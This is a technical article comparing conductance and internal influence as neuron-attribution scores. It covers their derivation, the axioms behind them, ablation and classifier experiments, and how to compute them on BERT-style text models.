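The formula for conductance contains the derivative of the hidden unit with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues found this slow to compute in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, so they limited one experiment to 100 images. Lundstrom and colleagues suspect the cause is the design of such libraries, which are efficient at differentiating one output with respect to many inputs but not at differentiating a whole layer of units.

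Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the total can do without these derivatives. They first cleared up an ambiguity in the notation, in which x_i stands both for the final value of the input and for its value along the path. Write x_i(α) = x'_i + α(x_i − x'_i) for the value along the path, and y(α) for the value of the hidden unit at that point. The total conductance is

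Cond^y(x) = Σ_i (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)·(∂y/∂x_i) dα

The derivation has three steps:

1. Each input moves along the path at a constant rate, dx_i/dα = x_i − x'_i. Replace the factor in front of the integral with this rate. Since it is constant, it can go inside the integral:

   Cond^y(x) = Σ_i ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)·(∂y/∂x_i)·(dx_i/dα) dα

2. Move the sum inside the integral as well. The term ∂F/∂y is the same for every input, so it comes out of the sum:

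   Cond^y(x) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · [Σ_i (∂y/∂x_i)·(dx_i/dα)] dα

3. By the chain rule, the sum in brackets is the rate at which the hidden unit itself changes along the path, dy/dα:

   Cond^y(x) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)·(dy/dα) dα

For y1 in the example network, y1(α) = 2α, so dy1/dα = 2, and the integral of 4α × 2 is 4. For y2, dy2/dα = −0.5, and the integral is 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5. Both values match the table. Without the factor dy/dα, the integral would be the internal influence.

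The result has the same form as a path method for inputs, with hidden units in place of the inputs. The path is the curve traced by the layer's values as the input moves in a straight line from x' to x. Computing the result requires only the layer's values at successive points and the gradients of the output with respect to the layer, so it takes about as long as ordinary integrated gradients. However, it no longer gives a separate score for each input, because the second step merges all the inputs. Lundstrom and colleagues recover part of this detail for a region of an image. At each point on the path, they move only the inputs in that region by a small step and use the resulting change in each hidden unit in place of its change along the path.

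Shrikumar and colleagues named their version Neuron Integrated Gradients. The software library Captum uses that name for a different method, which treats the hidden unit's value as the output and divides it among the inputs. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* lists total conductance as Layer Conductance and the per-input form as Neuron Conductance. Layer Conductance uses the shortcut above.

Captum also has a method named Layer Integrated Gradients, which is easy to confuse with total conductance. It follows a straight line in the hidden layer, from the layer's values at x' to its values at x, while conductance follows the curve between the same two points. They agree on the example network, where the curve happens to be straight, but in general they differ. Dhamdhere and colleagues give an example, in which y1 = x1², y2 = x2 and F = √y1·y2. For positive inputs, F is simply x1·x2. Moving from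 (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives these scores:

| Path in the hidden layer | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|
| The curve (α², α), as in conductance | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The straight line (α, α) | 1/3 | 2/3 |

(The paper gives 2/3 as the score of y1 on the straight line, but it leaves out a factor of 1/2 from the derivative.)

Integrated gradients gives 1/2 to each input. Each hidden unit depends on only one input, so we would expect each unit to get 1/2 too, and only the curve gives that result. In the 2019 version, Dhamdhere and colleagues say that the method of Shrikumar and colleagues treats the hidden layer as the input and applies integrated gradients there. That description fits the straight line better, but the method Shrikumar and colleagues derived follows the curve and gives exactly the total conductance.

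### Is conductance the only reasonable choice?

In the 2018 preprint, Dhamdhere and colleagues offered no uniqueness theorem for conductance and defended it as the natural result of applying the chain rule to integrated gradients. The 2019 version adds what they call a partial axiomatisation, with four axioms for scores of hidden units. The first three apply linearity, sensitivity (b) and completeness to a hidden layer. The fourth, partition consistency, is new. It applies when one group of hidden units depends only on one group of inputs and the rest of the layer depends only on the other inputs. The scores of that group of units must then have the same sum as the scores of that group of inputs.

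Their first theorem is that only path methods in the hidden layer, or weighted averages of them, satisfy the first three axioms. The path may depend on the inputs and on the lower part of the network, h, but not on the upper part, g. They prove this only for units that take whole-number values within a fixed range. They expect that a proof for continuous values would need heavy mathematics and have little practical relevance.

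The theorem leaves the choice of path open, and partition consistency narrows it. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that when integrated gradients supplies the inputs' scores, no method can satisfy this axiom by following a single path that does not depend on h. If a hidden layer merely copies the inputs, partition consistency requires each copy to have the same score as its input, so the method must give the same scores as integrated gradients on every function. In the example above, it would then give the straight line's scores, 1/3 and 2/3, but partition consistency requires 1/2 and 1/2. The paper's proof also cites the 2017 uniqueness claim that Lerma and Lucas disproved, but the argument works without it.

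Conductance satisfies partition consistency. If one group of units depends only on x1 and x2, and the other units depend on neither, the group's total conductance equals the integrated gradients of x1 plus those of x2. This is because the group has zero conductance for every other input, and the other units have zero conductance for x1 and x2.

This is a good argument against the straight line, but it doesn't rule out every alternative to conductance. Partition consistency applies only where a network splits into separate parts. In a layer where every unit depends on every input, the only possible group is the whole layer, so the axiom adds nothing to completeness. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that a uniqueness proof would need another axiom.

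They also state that DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and Deep SHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT based on Shapley values, satisfy all four axioms. They reject these methods because a unit's score can change when the network computes something else in a different way. For example, if F = y1·y2, with y1 = x1 and y2 = x2, all three methods give each unit 1/2 at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline input. If two units that each compute √x2 replace y2, and the network multiplies all three units together, the output and y1 stay the same, but the score of y1 falls to 1/3. Its conductance stays at 1/2, and the two new units get 1/4 each.

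Some such changes do affect conductance, however. Suppose we keep y1 = x1 + x2 in the example network but replace the other unit with y2 = x1. To compute the same function, the upper part must become F = y1² − 1.5·y1 + 1.5·y2. The conductance of y1 is now 1 instead of 4, although y1 has the same value as before for every input. This is defensible, since the new network uses y1 differently. But it means that a unit's conductance depends on which other units share its layer, even when the unit and the network's output stay the same.

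The later uniqueness results for integrated gradients don't settle the matter. Lundstrom and colleagues confirm that conductance is a path method in the hidden layer and that its per-input scores add up to integrated gradients. They also extend the per-input form to groups of units and to sequences of units in successive layers. But their uniqueness theorem applies to scores for inputs. The theorem relies on non-decreasing positivity, the axiom that forbids negative scores when the output never falls on the way from x' to x, and leads to monotone paths.

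As they point out, the path in a hidden layer may not be monotone, because a hidden unit can rise and then fall while the input moves steadily in one direction. Take a single input x that goes from 0 to 1, with y1 = x, y2 = 4x(1 − x) and F = y1·y2. Here y2 starts at 0, rises to 1 and returns to 0, and F is zero at both ends. The conductance of y1 is 2/3 and that of y2 is −2/3, because y2 rises while y1 is low and falls after y1 has grown, so its fall lowers F more than its rise raised it. A hidden unit that ends at its baseline value can therefore have a large conductance, whereas an input that does so always scores zero under integrated gradients.

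If we treat y1 and y2 as inputs that start at (0, 0) and end at (1, 0), this result violates non-decreasing positivity, since F never falls on the direct route between those points. The theorem therefore can't justify conductance. Lundstrom and colleagues conjecture that without this axiom, the remaining ones allow only averages of path methods, including those whose paths double back. Even a proof of this would not show which path to use in a hidden layer.

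The four characterisations by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn are also about inputs. One could apply them to a hidden layer by treating its values as the inputs of g, but they would then characterise integrated gradients along the straight line in that layer, not conductance.

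## Why the two scores disagree: sign, scale and the first tests

Along a path from a baseline input, the formulas for the two scores differ by a single factor:

- Internal influence of y = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) dα
- Conductance of y = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)·(dy/dα) dα

The factor dy/dα is the rate at which the unit's value changes along the path. Internal influence leaves it out, so two units can get the same score even if one's value barely changes and the other's changes a lot, or if one's falls and the other's rises.

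Both effects appear in the example network (y1 = x1 + x2, y2 = −x2/2, F = y1² + 3·y2), with input (1, 1) and baseline input (0, 0). The last column gives the drop in F when we reset one unit to its value at the baseline input and leave the other unchanged.

| Unit | Change along the path | Internal influence | Conductance | Drop in F after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| y2 | −0.5 | 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

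Internal influence ranks y2 first with a positive score, while conductance ranks y1 first and gives y2 a negative score. Ablation scores match conductance exactly, but only because F is the sum of a term in y1 and a term in y2.

In both rows, conductance equals internal influence multiplied by the unit's change. This is true of any unit that moves at a constant rate, because dy/dα is then a constant and comes out of the integral. Other units have an extra term:

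conductance = internal influence × (y(x) − y(x')) + C

Here C is the covariance of ∂F/∂y and dy/dα along the path. C is positive if the unit tends to rise fastest where the output responds to it most strongly. If a unit rises and then falls, C can account for all of its conductance. In the earlier example with y1 = x, y2 = 4x(1 − x) and F = y1·y2, the internal influence of y2 is 1/2 and its total change is zero, so its conductance of −2/3 comes entirely from C.

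Internal influence also depends on the scale of the unit. Suppose we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The network still computes the same function, but the unit's value is ten times larger and the gradient ten times smaller. Its internal influence therefore falls to a tenth, while its conductance stays the same. So a ranking of a layer's units by internal influence partly reflects how scale is divided between each unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Shrikumar and colleagues similarly say that the measure can do badly in practice because it doesn't account for the scale of the activations.

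### Three small networks

Dhamdhere and colleagues use three networks, each with a single hidden unit, to argue for conductance. One is the capped network, z = min(y, 1) with y = 2x.

The second example is meant to show that gradient times activation can overshoot. The hidden unit is y = x, the output is max(y − 1, 0), and the baseline input is 0. They set the input to 1 − ε, slightly below 1, and claim that the gradient there is 1. It is zero, so gradient times activation gives the correct score of zero. The example works if the input is slightly above 1. At x = 1.1 the output is 0.1, but the gradient is 1 and the activation is 1.1, so their product is 1.1. This misprint and the one in the capped network remain in the 2019 version.

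The third network reverses the sign of its input. The hidden unit is y = −x and the output is y itself, so the output falls from 0 to −1 as x goes from 0 to 1. The corrected examples give these scores:

| Network | Change in output | Gradient × activation | Internal influence | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Overshoot, x = 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Sign reversal, x = 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

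Conductance matches the change in output every time because, when a layer has only one unit, completeness requires that unit to receive the whole change. Any other complete score, such as DeepLIFT's, would also pass this test.

Dhamdhere and colleagues add that gradient times activation can even have the wrong sign, but they don't give an example. We can construct one by changing the output of the second network to 2·max(y − 1, 0) − y/2. At x = 1.1 the output is −0.35, but the gradient has just turned positive, so gradient times activation is 1.65. Internal influence is −0.32 and conductance is −0.35. Both have the correct sign because they average along the path, and the output slopes downwards for most of it.

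The sign-reversing network is the strongest example against internal influence. The method gives y a score of +1, which Dhamdhere and colleagues call highly undesirable because the output went down. But +1 is correct as a rate, because raising y by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01. The minus sign comes from the lower part of the network, which turned a rise in x into a fall in y, and internal influence differentiates only the upper part. The example therefore shows an error in internal influence only if the score is meant to be a share of the change in output.

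### Removing filters from Inception

In the 2018 preprint, Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the scores against ablation on Inception. They took 100 ImageNet validation images and scored 5,484 filters in nine layers by their effect on the top label's pre-softmax score. For each image, they ablated the ten filters with the highest conductance one at a time and recorded how far the label's score dropped. They calculated the correlation between the drops and the conductances, and repeated the process for three other measures.

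They ran a similar test on 100 movie-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, using the network in which they had looked for negation. Its 256 convolutional filters respond to groups of three to six words. The correlations are averages over the inputs, and 1 would mean perfect agreement:

| Measure | Inception | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | .07 | .19 |
| Internal influence | .487 | −.43 |
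| Conductance | .79 | .88 |
| Gradient × activation | .92 | .99 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues also counted how many filters they had to remove from Inception to change its prediction. When they removed filters in order of conductance, they needed 3.7 on average and never more than 16. Only three of the 100 images needed more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five images.

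The missing factor explains this large gap well. Suppose one filter has a gradient of 10 and an activation of 0.01, and another has a gradient of 1 and an activation of 5. The first ranks higher by internal influence, but setting it to zero lowers the output by only about 0.1, compared with about 5 for the second. A ranking by gradients can easily fill up with filters that are inactive on the image, and removing those filters doesn't change the output.

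For the same reason, the test could hardly have favoured internal influence. Ablation changes each unit by its full activation, but internal influence by definition doesn't include the size of the change. A test suited to internal influence would change every unit by the same small amount and compare the effects. Dhamdhere and colleagues also didn't try multiplying internal influence by the unit's change, which would have shown how much of conductance's advantage comes from that correction. They report the number of removals only for conductance and internal influence, so we can't tell from those counts whether conductance beats gradient times activation.

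The low correlations for activation agree with later work on language models. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) tests how well different scores find neurons that a model can do without. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation beat activation at this by two to four orders of magnitude. But those two methods shared only a small fraction of their top neurons, and which one did better depended on the model. A high correlation on one image network is therefore weak evidence about how the same score would rank on another network.

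### The negative correlation on text

The preprint's correlation of −.43 on the sentiment network suggests that internal influence is more misleading there than an uninformative score would be. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute this to the word vectors. Conductance has two factors that internal influence lacks, x_i − x'_i and ∂y/∂x_i. With a zero baseline input, the first is the word vector itself, and its values in this network are mostly negative. They conclude that omitting this factor can reverse the signs of the scores.

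This explanation is incomplete. The relevant quantity is the sum of the products of the two factors, which is the rate at which the hidden unit changes. Negative word vectors can still raise a filter's value if its weights are also negative. If the filter uses a ReLU, as their discussion implies, its activation can't be negative. Gradient times activation correlates almost perfectly with ablation here, so the effect of removing a filter should usually have the same sign as its gradient at the real input.

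For internal influence to correlate negatively with ablation, the gradients would often have to change sign along the path, or the filters with the steepest gradients would have to be the least active. Both are possible, but Dhamdhere and colleagues may instead have taken the gradients before the ReLU, where values can be negative. The result is good evidence that internal influence can fail badly on text, but they don't report enough to establish why.

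The preprint shows that signs matter in this network. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the sum of the ablation scores with the sum of their absolute values. The two would be equal in magnitude if all the filters pushed in the same direction. For most inputs the first sum was far smaller in magnitude, so the final score was what remained after large positive and negative effects cancelled. They also plotted the sign of each filter's conductance on about 4,000 sentences. Almost every filter pushed the score only towards positive sentiment or only towards negative, so a score that gets signs wrong would mix up two distinct groups of filters.

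### Why gradient times activation comes first

Gradient times activation does better than conductance on both networks, even though it fails in the capped network and overshoots in the second example. Dhamdhere and colleagues expected this result and regard it as an artefact of removing one filter at a time.

When we remove one unit, all the others keep their values at the real input. Gradient times activation also uses the gradient at the real input and assumes that this slope stays the same as the unit goes down to zero, so it gives the exact effect of removal when the output is linear in that unit. Conductance uses gradients from the whole path, where the other units also have different values. Two simple functions show the difference, with scores given for each unit. In both, y1 and y2 rise together from 0 to 1 at a constant rate, and the output rises from 0 to 1.

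| Output | Drop after removing one unit | Gradient × activation | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1·y2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| min(y1 + y2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Gradient times activation agrees perfectly with ablation in both rows. But the units' scores sum to 2 in the first row and 0 in the second, although the output changes by 1 in each. In the first row both units are necessary, so removing either one eliminates the whole output. In the second either unit is enough, so removing just one has no effect. Conductance divides the credit equally between the units in both cases, so it does worse on a test that removes single units.

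Something similar to the second row happens in real language models. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, describe six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They switched off almost all the other neurons in the same part of each of the six layers, then used KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes, to measure how far the model's predictions moved from the originals. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons present, between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one of them removed, and 4.56 with all six removed.

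The six neurons clearly matter as a group, but removing them one at a time doesn't show this. The problem doesn't arise in every group. In another, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

The test also favors gradient times activation because the ablation sets a filter's output to zero, which removes even what the filter contributed at the baseline input. Gradient times activation includes that contribution, while conductance leaves it out.

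How much the replacement value matters depends on the experiment. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the most important neurons for each of several domains from a model with 32 billion parameters, replacing each neuron's value with zero, its mean, or its value on an alternative input. All three gave the same broad result, with larger losses in the neurons' own domain than in the others. The comparison used whole groups of neurons, and scores for single units could be more sensitive to the choice of replacement.

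Shrikumar and colleagues changed both features of the test. Using a network that reads handwritten digits, they took the 10 per cent of units in a layer that had moved furthest from their baseline values, and returned all of them to those values at once. They then compared the actual change in output with the sum of the units' scores. These are the average errors, so lower is better:

| Score | First convolutional layer | Second convolutional layer |
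|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Gradient × change from baseline value | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422.2 | 145.7 |

Conductance did no better than the gradient multiplied by the unit's change, and DeepLIFT beat both. Conductance also took 564 seconds, compared with about 14 for the simpler product. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that the tie between conductance and the product may not carry over to other networks, because they chose an output before the softmax to avoid saturation, the problem that averaging along a path is meant to solve. The warning is fair, but neither ablation study gives an empirical reason to prefer conductance to the faster product. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) scores neurons by gradient times activation because this needs only one backward pass.

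### Selecting filters for a classifier

The 2019 version of the conductance paper drops the ablation results and relies instead on another experiment from the preprint. Dhamdhere and colleagues reason that if a filter is important for a class, its value should help to recognise other images of that class.

They chose four sets of five ImageNet labels: dog breeds, water vessels and two random sets. For each label, they used about 30 images to score the filters and 20 for testing. They selected the filters with the highest total score for any of the five labels, trained a simple linear classifier on only those filters' values, and measured its accuracy. The 2019 version adds a text task, in which a convolutional network sorts questions by the type of answer they need, such as a number or a date. For this task, they used 2,265 questions to select the filters and 566 for testing.

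| Task | Score used for selection | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, four sets combined | Activation | 46.5% | 48.5% | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| | Gradient × activation | 56.9% | 76.0% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| | Internal influence | 48.5% | 62.2% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| | Conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 86.0% | 87.8% |
| Questions | Activation | 54.2% | 84.9% | 91.5% | 92.1% |
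| | Gradient × activation | 73.2% | 90.4% | 92.0% | 91.4% |
| | Internal influence | 80.6% | 85.2% | 85.6% | 91.5% |
| | Conductance | 86.6% | 91.5% | 93.2% | 93.6% |

Conductance has the highest accuracy in every column. Its lead is largest with five filters, where choosing well matters most. With 20 filters, it leads gradient times activation by 3.4 points on the images and the next best score by less than 2 points on the questions. These leads are small for test sets of this size. The results for single sets of images are noisier still. For water vessels with 15 filters, internal influence beat conductance, 71.95 per cent to 70.73. Every accuracy for that set is a multiple of 1/82, so the difference is probably one photograph.

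This experiment avoids the bias of single-unit ablation, and it is the only one of these tests in which conductance beats gradient times activation. But it measures how well a filter's value predicts the class, not how much the network relies on that filter. A filter could detect boats very well and have no effect on the network's answer. The experiment also disadvantages internal influence again, because a filter with a steep gradient and a nearly constant value is no use to the linear classifier.

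Internal influence worked much better than activation for the class experts of Leino and colleagues, which kept the original network's weights. Leino and colleagues averaged influence over real images of a class, while Dhamdhere and colleagues averaged it over the path from a baseline input. The two papers reach different conclusions about internal influence partly because they tested different versions of it on different tasks.

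### Must the scores add up?

Leino and colleagues replied to the criticism in the published version of their paper. They say the criticism depends on insisting on completeness in advance, a position they find "difficult to get behind". Influence measures how sensitive the output is to a unit, and sensitivities need not add up to any particular total. In the linear model f = 5·x1 + 2·x2, for example, nobody objects when the sum of the coefficients, 7, differs from the output.

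Leino and colleagues also argue that even measures meant for dividing credit can do without completeness. Their example comes from game theory, where power indices measure how much say each voter has. Suppose three people decide by majority. If each votes yes or no at random, any two of them will split half of the time, so the third has a 1/2 chance of casting the deciding vote. That chance is each voter's Banzhaf index, and the three scores sum to 1.5. The Shapley–Shubik index gives each voter 1/3, and the scores sum to 1. They cite the game theorist Philip Straffin, who showed that the right index depends on whether the voters act independently, with the Banzhaf index suited to voters who do.

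The example shows that completeness is optional, but it supports internal influence less than it seems to. Let p be the probability that each voter says yes. The chance that the other two split is 2p(1 − p). The Banzhaf index is this chance at p = 1/2, and the Shapley–Shubik index is its average over all p from 0 to 1, which is 1/3. The two indices therefore differ only in the distribution they average over, much as two internal influence scores differ when the user changes the distribution of interest. But every voter makes the same move, from no to yes, while hidden units move by different amounts, which is why the path version of internal influence doesn't satisfy completeness. Straffin's result has no bearing on whether a score should leave those amounts out.

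Completeness also puts scores from different layers on a common scale, because each layer's scores have the same total. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, want this property for a newer gradient-based score. Their language models contain layers that multiply two signals together, and gradient times activation counts the product twice, as it did for y1·y2. An effect that passed through several such layers would double at each one. They halve the gradient at each multiplication, which restores completeness without averaging along a path.

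A score can be complete without being informative. For example, dividing the change in output equally among all the units in a layer would satisfy completeness, but the resulting scores would contain no information about any individual unit.

Because conductances add up to the change in output from the baseline, their signs also depend on the baseline input. If we move the baseline in the example network from (0, 0) to (2, 2), y2 rises from −1 to −0.5 instead of falling from 0 to −0.5, and its conductance changes from −1.5 to 1.5. Its internal influence is 3 in both cases. A negative conductance therefore means that the unit's movement from a particular baseline lowered the output, not that the unit lowers the output in general.

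### Which question each score answers

Conductance measures how much a unit contributed to the difference between two outputs. The example network gives 0 at (0, 0) and 2.5 at (1, 1) because y1 added 4 and y2 subtracted 1.5. Internal influence would be misleading here, as it gives y2 the higher score.

Someone who wants to change the output by adjusting a unit needs a rate, such as y2's internal influence of 3. Reading y2's conductance of −1.5 as a rate would lead them to push y2 the wrong way. Even for this purpose, the ordinary gradient is sometimes a better choice than the path version of internal influence. At (1, 1), raising y1 by 0.1 raises F by 0.41. The gradient of 4 predicts a rise of 0.4, while the path average of 2 predicts only 0.2, because it includes points where F is less steep. The average is useful mainly when the gradient at the real input has saturated, or when the user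 cares about a whole set of inputs, as Leino and colleagues did with their classes.

The direct way to find out what deleting a single unit does is to delete it and measure the change in the output. If there are too many units to test, gradient times activation gives an estimate with little computation. Ranking units by their contribution to one prediction is a different task. For that, conductance is the better of the two 2018 scores, because internal influence can rank a unit first even if its activation never changed.

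## Computing both scores on a text model

Both scores are integrals along a path, so they need to be approximated with a Riemann sum, which adds up values at a finite number of points. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) describes this approximation for integrated gradients. One set of model runs is enough to compute both scores.

### The algorithm

A language model receives each token as an index into its vocabulary. Interpolating between indices would be meaningless, because the token halfway down the list from "cat" to "dog" could be anything. The path therefore runs through the embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for the tokens. With n steps, the procedure is:

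1. Look up the embeddings E of the real sentence, and choose baseline embeddings E' of the same shape.
2. For each i from 0 to n, run the model on E' + (i/n)(E − E').
3. At each point, record the value y_i of every hidden unit in the chosen layer.
4. Run a backward pass from the quantity of interest to that layer, which gives the gradient g_i for every unit.
5. Combine the results for each unit:

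   conductance ≈ Σ_{i=1}^{n} g_i·(y_i − y_{i−1})

   internal influence ≈ (1/n)·Σ_{i=1}^{n} g_i

The formula for conductance comes from Shrikumar and colleagues, who showed that a unit's own change can replace its derivatives with respect to all the inputs.

The procedure scores every unit in a layer with n + 1 forward passes and n backward passes, however many units there are. In the smaller of the two original BERT models, each token has a vector of 768 numbers at every layer, so a ten-token sentence has 7,680 hidden units per layer.

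In the example network (y1 = x1 + x2, y2 = −x2/2, F = y1² + 3·y2), two steps from (0, 0) to (1, 1) give three points. At these points, y1 is 0, 1 and 2, and the gradient of F with respect to y1 is 0, 2 and 4. With the gradient taken at the end of each step, the estimated conductance of y1 is 2 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 6 and its estimated internal influence is (2 + 4)/2 = 3. The exact values are 4 and 2.

### How many steps

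The two-step scores are too high because the formulas use the gradient at the end of each step, and the gradient of y1 rises along the path. A left-hand sum uses the gradient at the start of each step, so its scores are too low.

| Steps | Conductance of y1, right-hand sum | Left-hand sum | Midpoints | Internal influence of y1, right-hand sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4 | 2.2 |
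| 50 | 4.08 | 3.92 | 4 | 2.04 |
| Exact | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

With n steps, the right-hand sum for conductance is 4 + 4/n, so doubling n halves the error. The conductance of y2 is exactly −1.5 for any n because its gradient is constant.

Taking the gradient at the midpoint of each step gives exactly 4 here because the gradient of y1 rises linearly. But it needs extra forward passes, since the formula also uses the unit's value at both ends of the step. Averaging the gradients at the two ends also gives exactly 4 and takes less computation, because the algorithm has already computed all of them except the one at the baseline input. In a real network neither rule is exact, but both are usually more accurate than a one-sided sum.

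For integrated gradients, Google Cloud recommends starting with 50 steps and adding more, up to its service's limit of 100, until the scores sum to nearly the right total. In *Which Neurons Matter in IR*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024) used 100 steps to compute conductance in a BERT model that judges whether a passage is relevant to a search query, and checked that 100 steps were enough.

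Some layers need more steps than others. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, applied integrated gradients to hidden layers of image models and found that the error tends to be smaller for layers close to the output, since less curvature remains between them and the output.

### Checking the total

Completeness provides a test of the approximation, because the conductances of a full layer should sum to F(x) − F(x'), which takes only two forward passes to compute. In the example network, this target is 2.5. Right-hand sums give a total of 2.9 with 10 steps, 16 per cent too high, and 2.58 with 50 steps, 3.2 per cent too high. The error first falls below 5 per cent at 33 steps.

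If the total is wrong, doubling the number of steps usually shows why. The error shrinks if it came from the approximation. If it stays the same, some path from the input to the output, such as a skip connection, probably bypasses the chosen units.

A correct total doesn't guarantee correct scores, because errors in different units can cancel. Cui and Fan nevertheless propose the gap between the total and its target as the main measure of an attribution's quality, in place of tests that remove parts of the input. The gap isn't sufficient for this. Their method follows a straight line in the hidden layer, while conductance follows a curve, and both have the right total even when they divide it differently, as in the earlier example with F = √y1·y2. The gap shows only whether the sum is close to the integral that the user meant to compute, not which method is better.

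Internal influence has no such check, because nobody knows in advance what the average gradients should add up to. One can double the number of steps and see whether the scores move. One can also compute conductance from the same runs. If its total is far from the expected value, the points are probably too sparse for internal influence too. A good total is weaker evidence, because internal influence also counts the gradients of units that aren't changing, which conductance ignores.

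### The baseline input for text

An image has an obvious candidate for an uninformative input, a black picture. Text has at least three:

- The zero embedding replaces every word's vector with zeros. It is simple, but no token has this vector, so the model never met it in training.
- The [PAD] embedding belongs to the token that fills up short sentences. Models normally hide padding from the attention heads, so there is no guarantee that they treat it as neutral when they can see it. For this baseline input, the attention mask should stay as it is for the real sentence.
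- The [MASK] embedding belongs to the token that BERT learned to read as a missing word. This makes it a natural choice for BERT, but in training BERT saw only about 15 per cent of a text's tokens chosen for prediction, never a whole sentence of masks.

Vast and colleagues compared the first two. They wanted a baseline input for which their model gives "relevant" and "non-relevant" equal probability. They replaced some or all of the tokens in 1,000 examples from a dataset of web searches and measured the average gap between the two probabilities.

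| Input | Probability of "relevant" minus "non-relevant" |
|---|---|
| Original | 1 |
| Query replaced with [PAD] | 1 |
| Query replaced with zeros | 1 |
| Everything replaced with zeros | 0.67 |
| Everything replaced with [PAD] | 0.21 |

After the query was removed, the model still classified the passage as relevant to the query with certainty. An input that looks uninformative to a person can therefore be far from neutral for the model. Even with the best option, an input made entirely of padding, the model's output was about 0.6 for "relevant" and 0.4 for "non-relevant".

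Vast and colleagues used full padding as the baseline input, then removed the neurons with the highest conductance. Removing the top 1 per cent for the "non-relevant" label cut a standard measure of ranking quality by about half, while removing random neurons cut it by about 1 per cent or less. Their conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with a zero-vector baseline input, but the largest drops were smaller, and more of the important neurons were in the middle layers and fewer in the last two. So the baseline input can change where the important units seem to be. These results come from one model and two baseline inputs, and the size of the effect could easily differ elsewhere.

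Cui and Fan reject choosing a baseline input by its output and accept any input, as long as the user reads the scores as an explanation of the difference between the two outputs. They are right that completeness holds for every baseline input, but the user still has to decide which difference is worth explaining. Suppose a model that fills in a missing verb scores "is" 4 points above "are" for the real sentence, and 1.2 points above it when every token is [MASK]. Conductance then divides up only the remaining 2.8 points, which are what the words of the sentence add to the model's general preference for "is". That is a sensible difference to explain, but readers also need to know that the model favors "is" by 1.2 points at the baseline.

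### Position embeddings and points between words

BERT adds a position vector and a segment vector to each token's word vector. The segment vector marks which of two texts the token belongs to. The user has to decide whether these two vectors also change along the path. It is usually better to keep them fixed. The baseline input then has a blank in place of each word but keeps the same positions and segments, so the scores describe the effect of the words rather than of the positions.

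A zero baseline input gives a stronger reason to move only the word vectors. After adding the three vectors, BERT normalises the sum by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This cancels any change of scale, so half of the sum gives practically the same result as the whole. If the entire sum moves from zero to its real value, the model receives the real sentence at every point except the start. The output jumps at once and then stays flat, and no practical number of steps will capture the jump. Internal influence would equal the gradient at the real input. Moving only the word vectors avoids this because the proportions of the three vectors in the sum then change along the path.

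Whichever vectors move, most points on the path still match no text, and the gradients there may not resemble those at any real sentence. Checking completeness can't detect this problem, because the scores add up even when the path runs through meaningless inputs. The practical safeguard is to try a second baseline input, as Vast and colleagues did, and to trust only the findings that hold with both.

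### The quantity of interest

For a choice between two words, such as "is" and "are", the comparative quantity should be the difference between their scores before the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it keeps growing as the model becomes more certain. A probability flattens out near 1, where its gradients are close to zero.

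The output token being scored must also stay the same along the path. If the score always comes from the highest-ranked token, that token may be "the" for the baseline input and "are" for the real sentence. The conductances still sum to the difference between the two top scores, but that difference compares two different words and doesn't explain either one. It is better to find the top token for the real sentence first and then use that token's score along the whole path.

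### From a vector to a single score

A token's hidden vector has hundreds of coordinates, but researchers often want one score per token. For conductance, they can add up the coordinates' scores. The sum is the token's share of the change in output, and the shares of all the tokens in a layer add up to the whole change.

The sum also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Write h for the vector and g for the gradient with respect to it. Suppose we describe the same vector in new coordinates, Ah, where A is an invertible matrix. Each change Δh becomes AΔh, and the gradient becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀg. The two matrices cancel in the product:

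((A⁻¹)ᵀg)·(AΔh) = g·Δh

Internal influence uses only the gradient, so nothing cancels. We can see this by treating y1 and y2 in the example network as one vector and replacing them with u = y1 + y2 and v = y2. The output is still the same function, now written as F = (u − v)² + 3v.

| Coordinates | Internal influences | Their sum | Conductances | Their sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1, y2 | 2 and 3 | 5 | 4 and −1.5 | 2.5 |
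| u, v | 2 and 1 | 3 | 3 and −0.5 | 2.5 |

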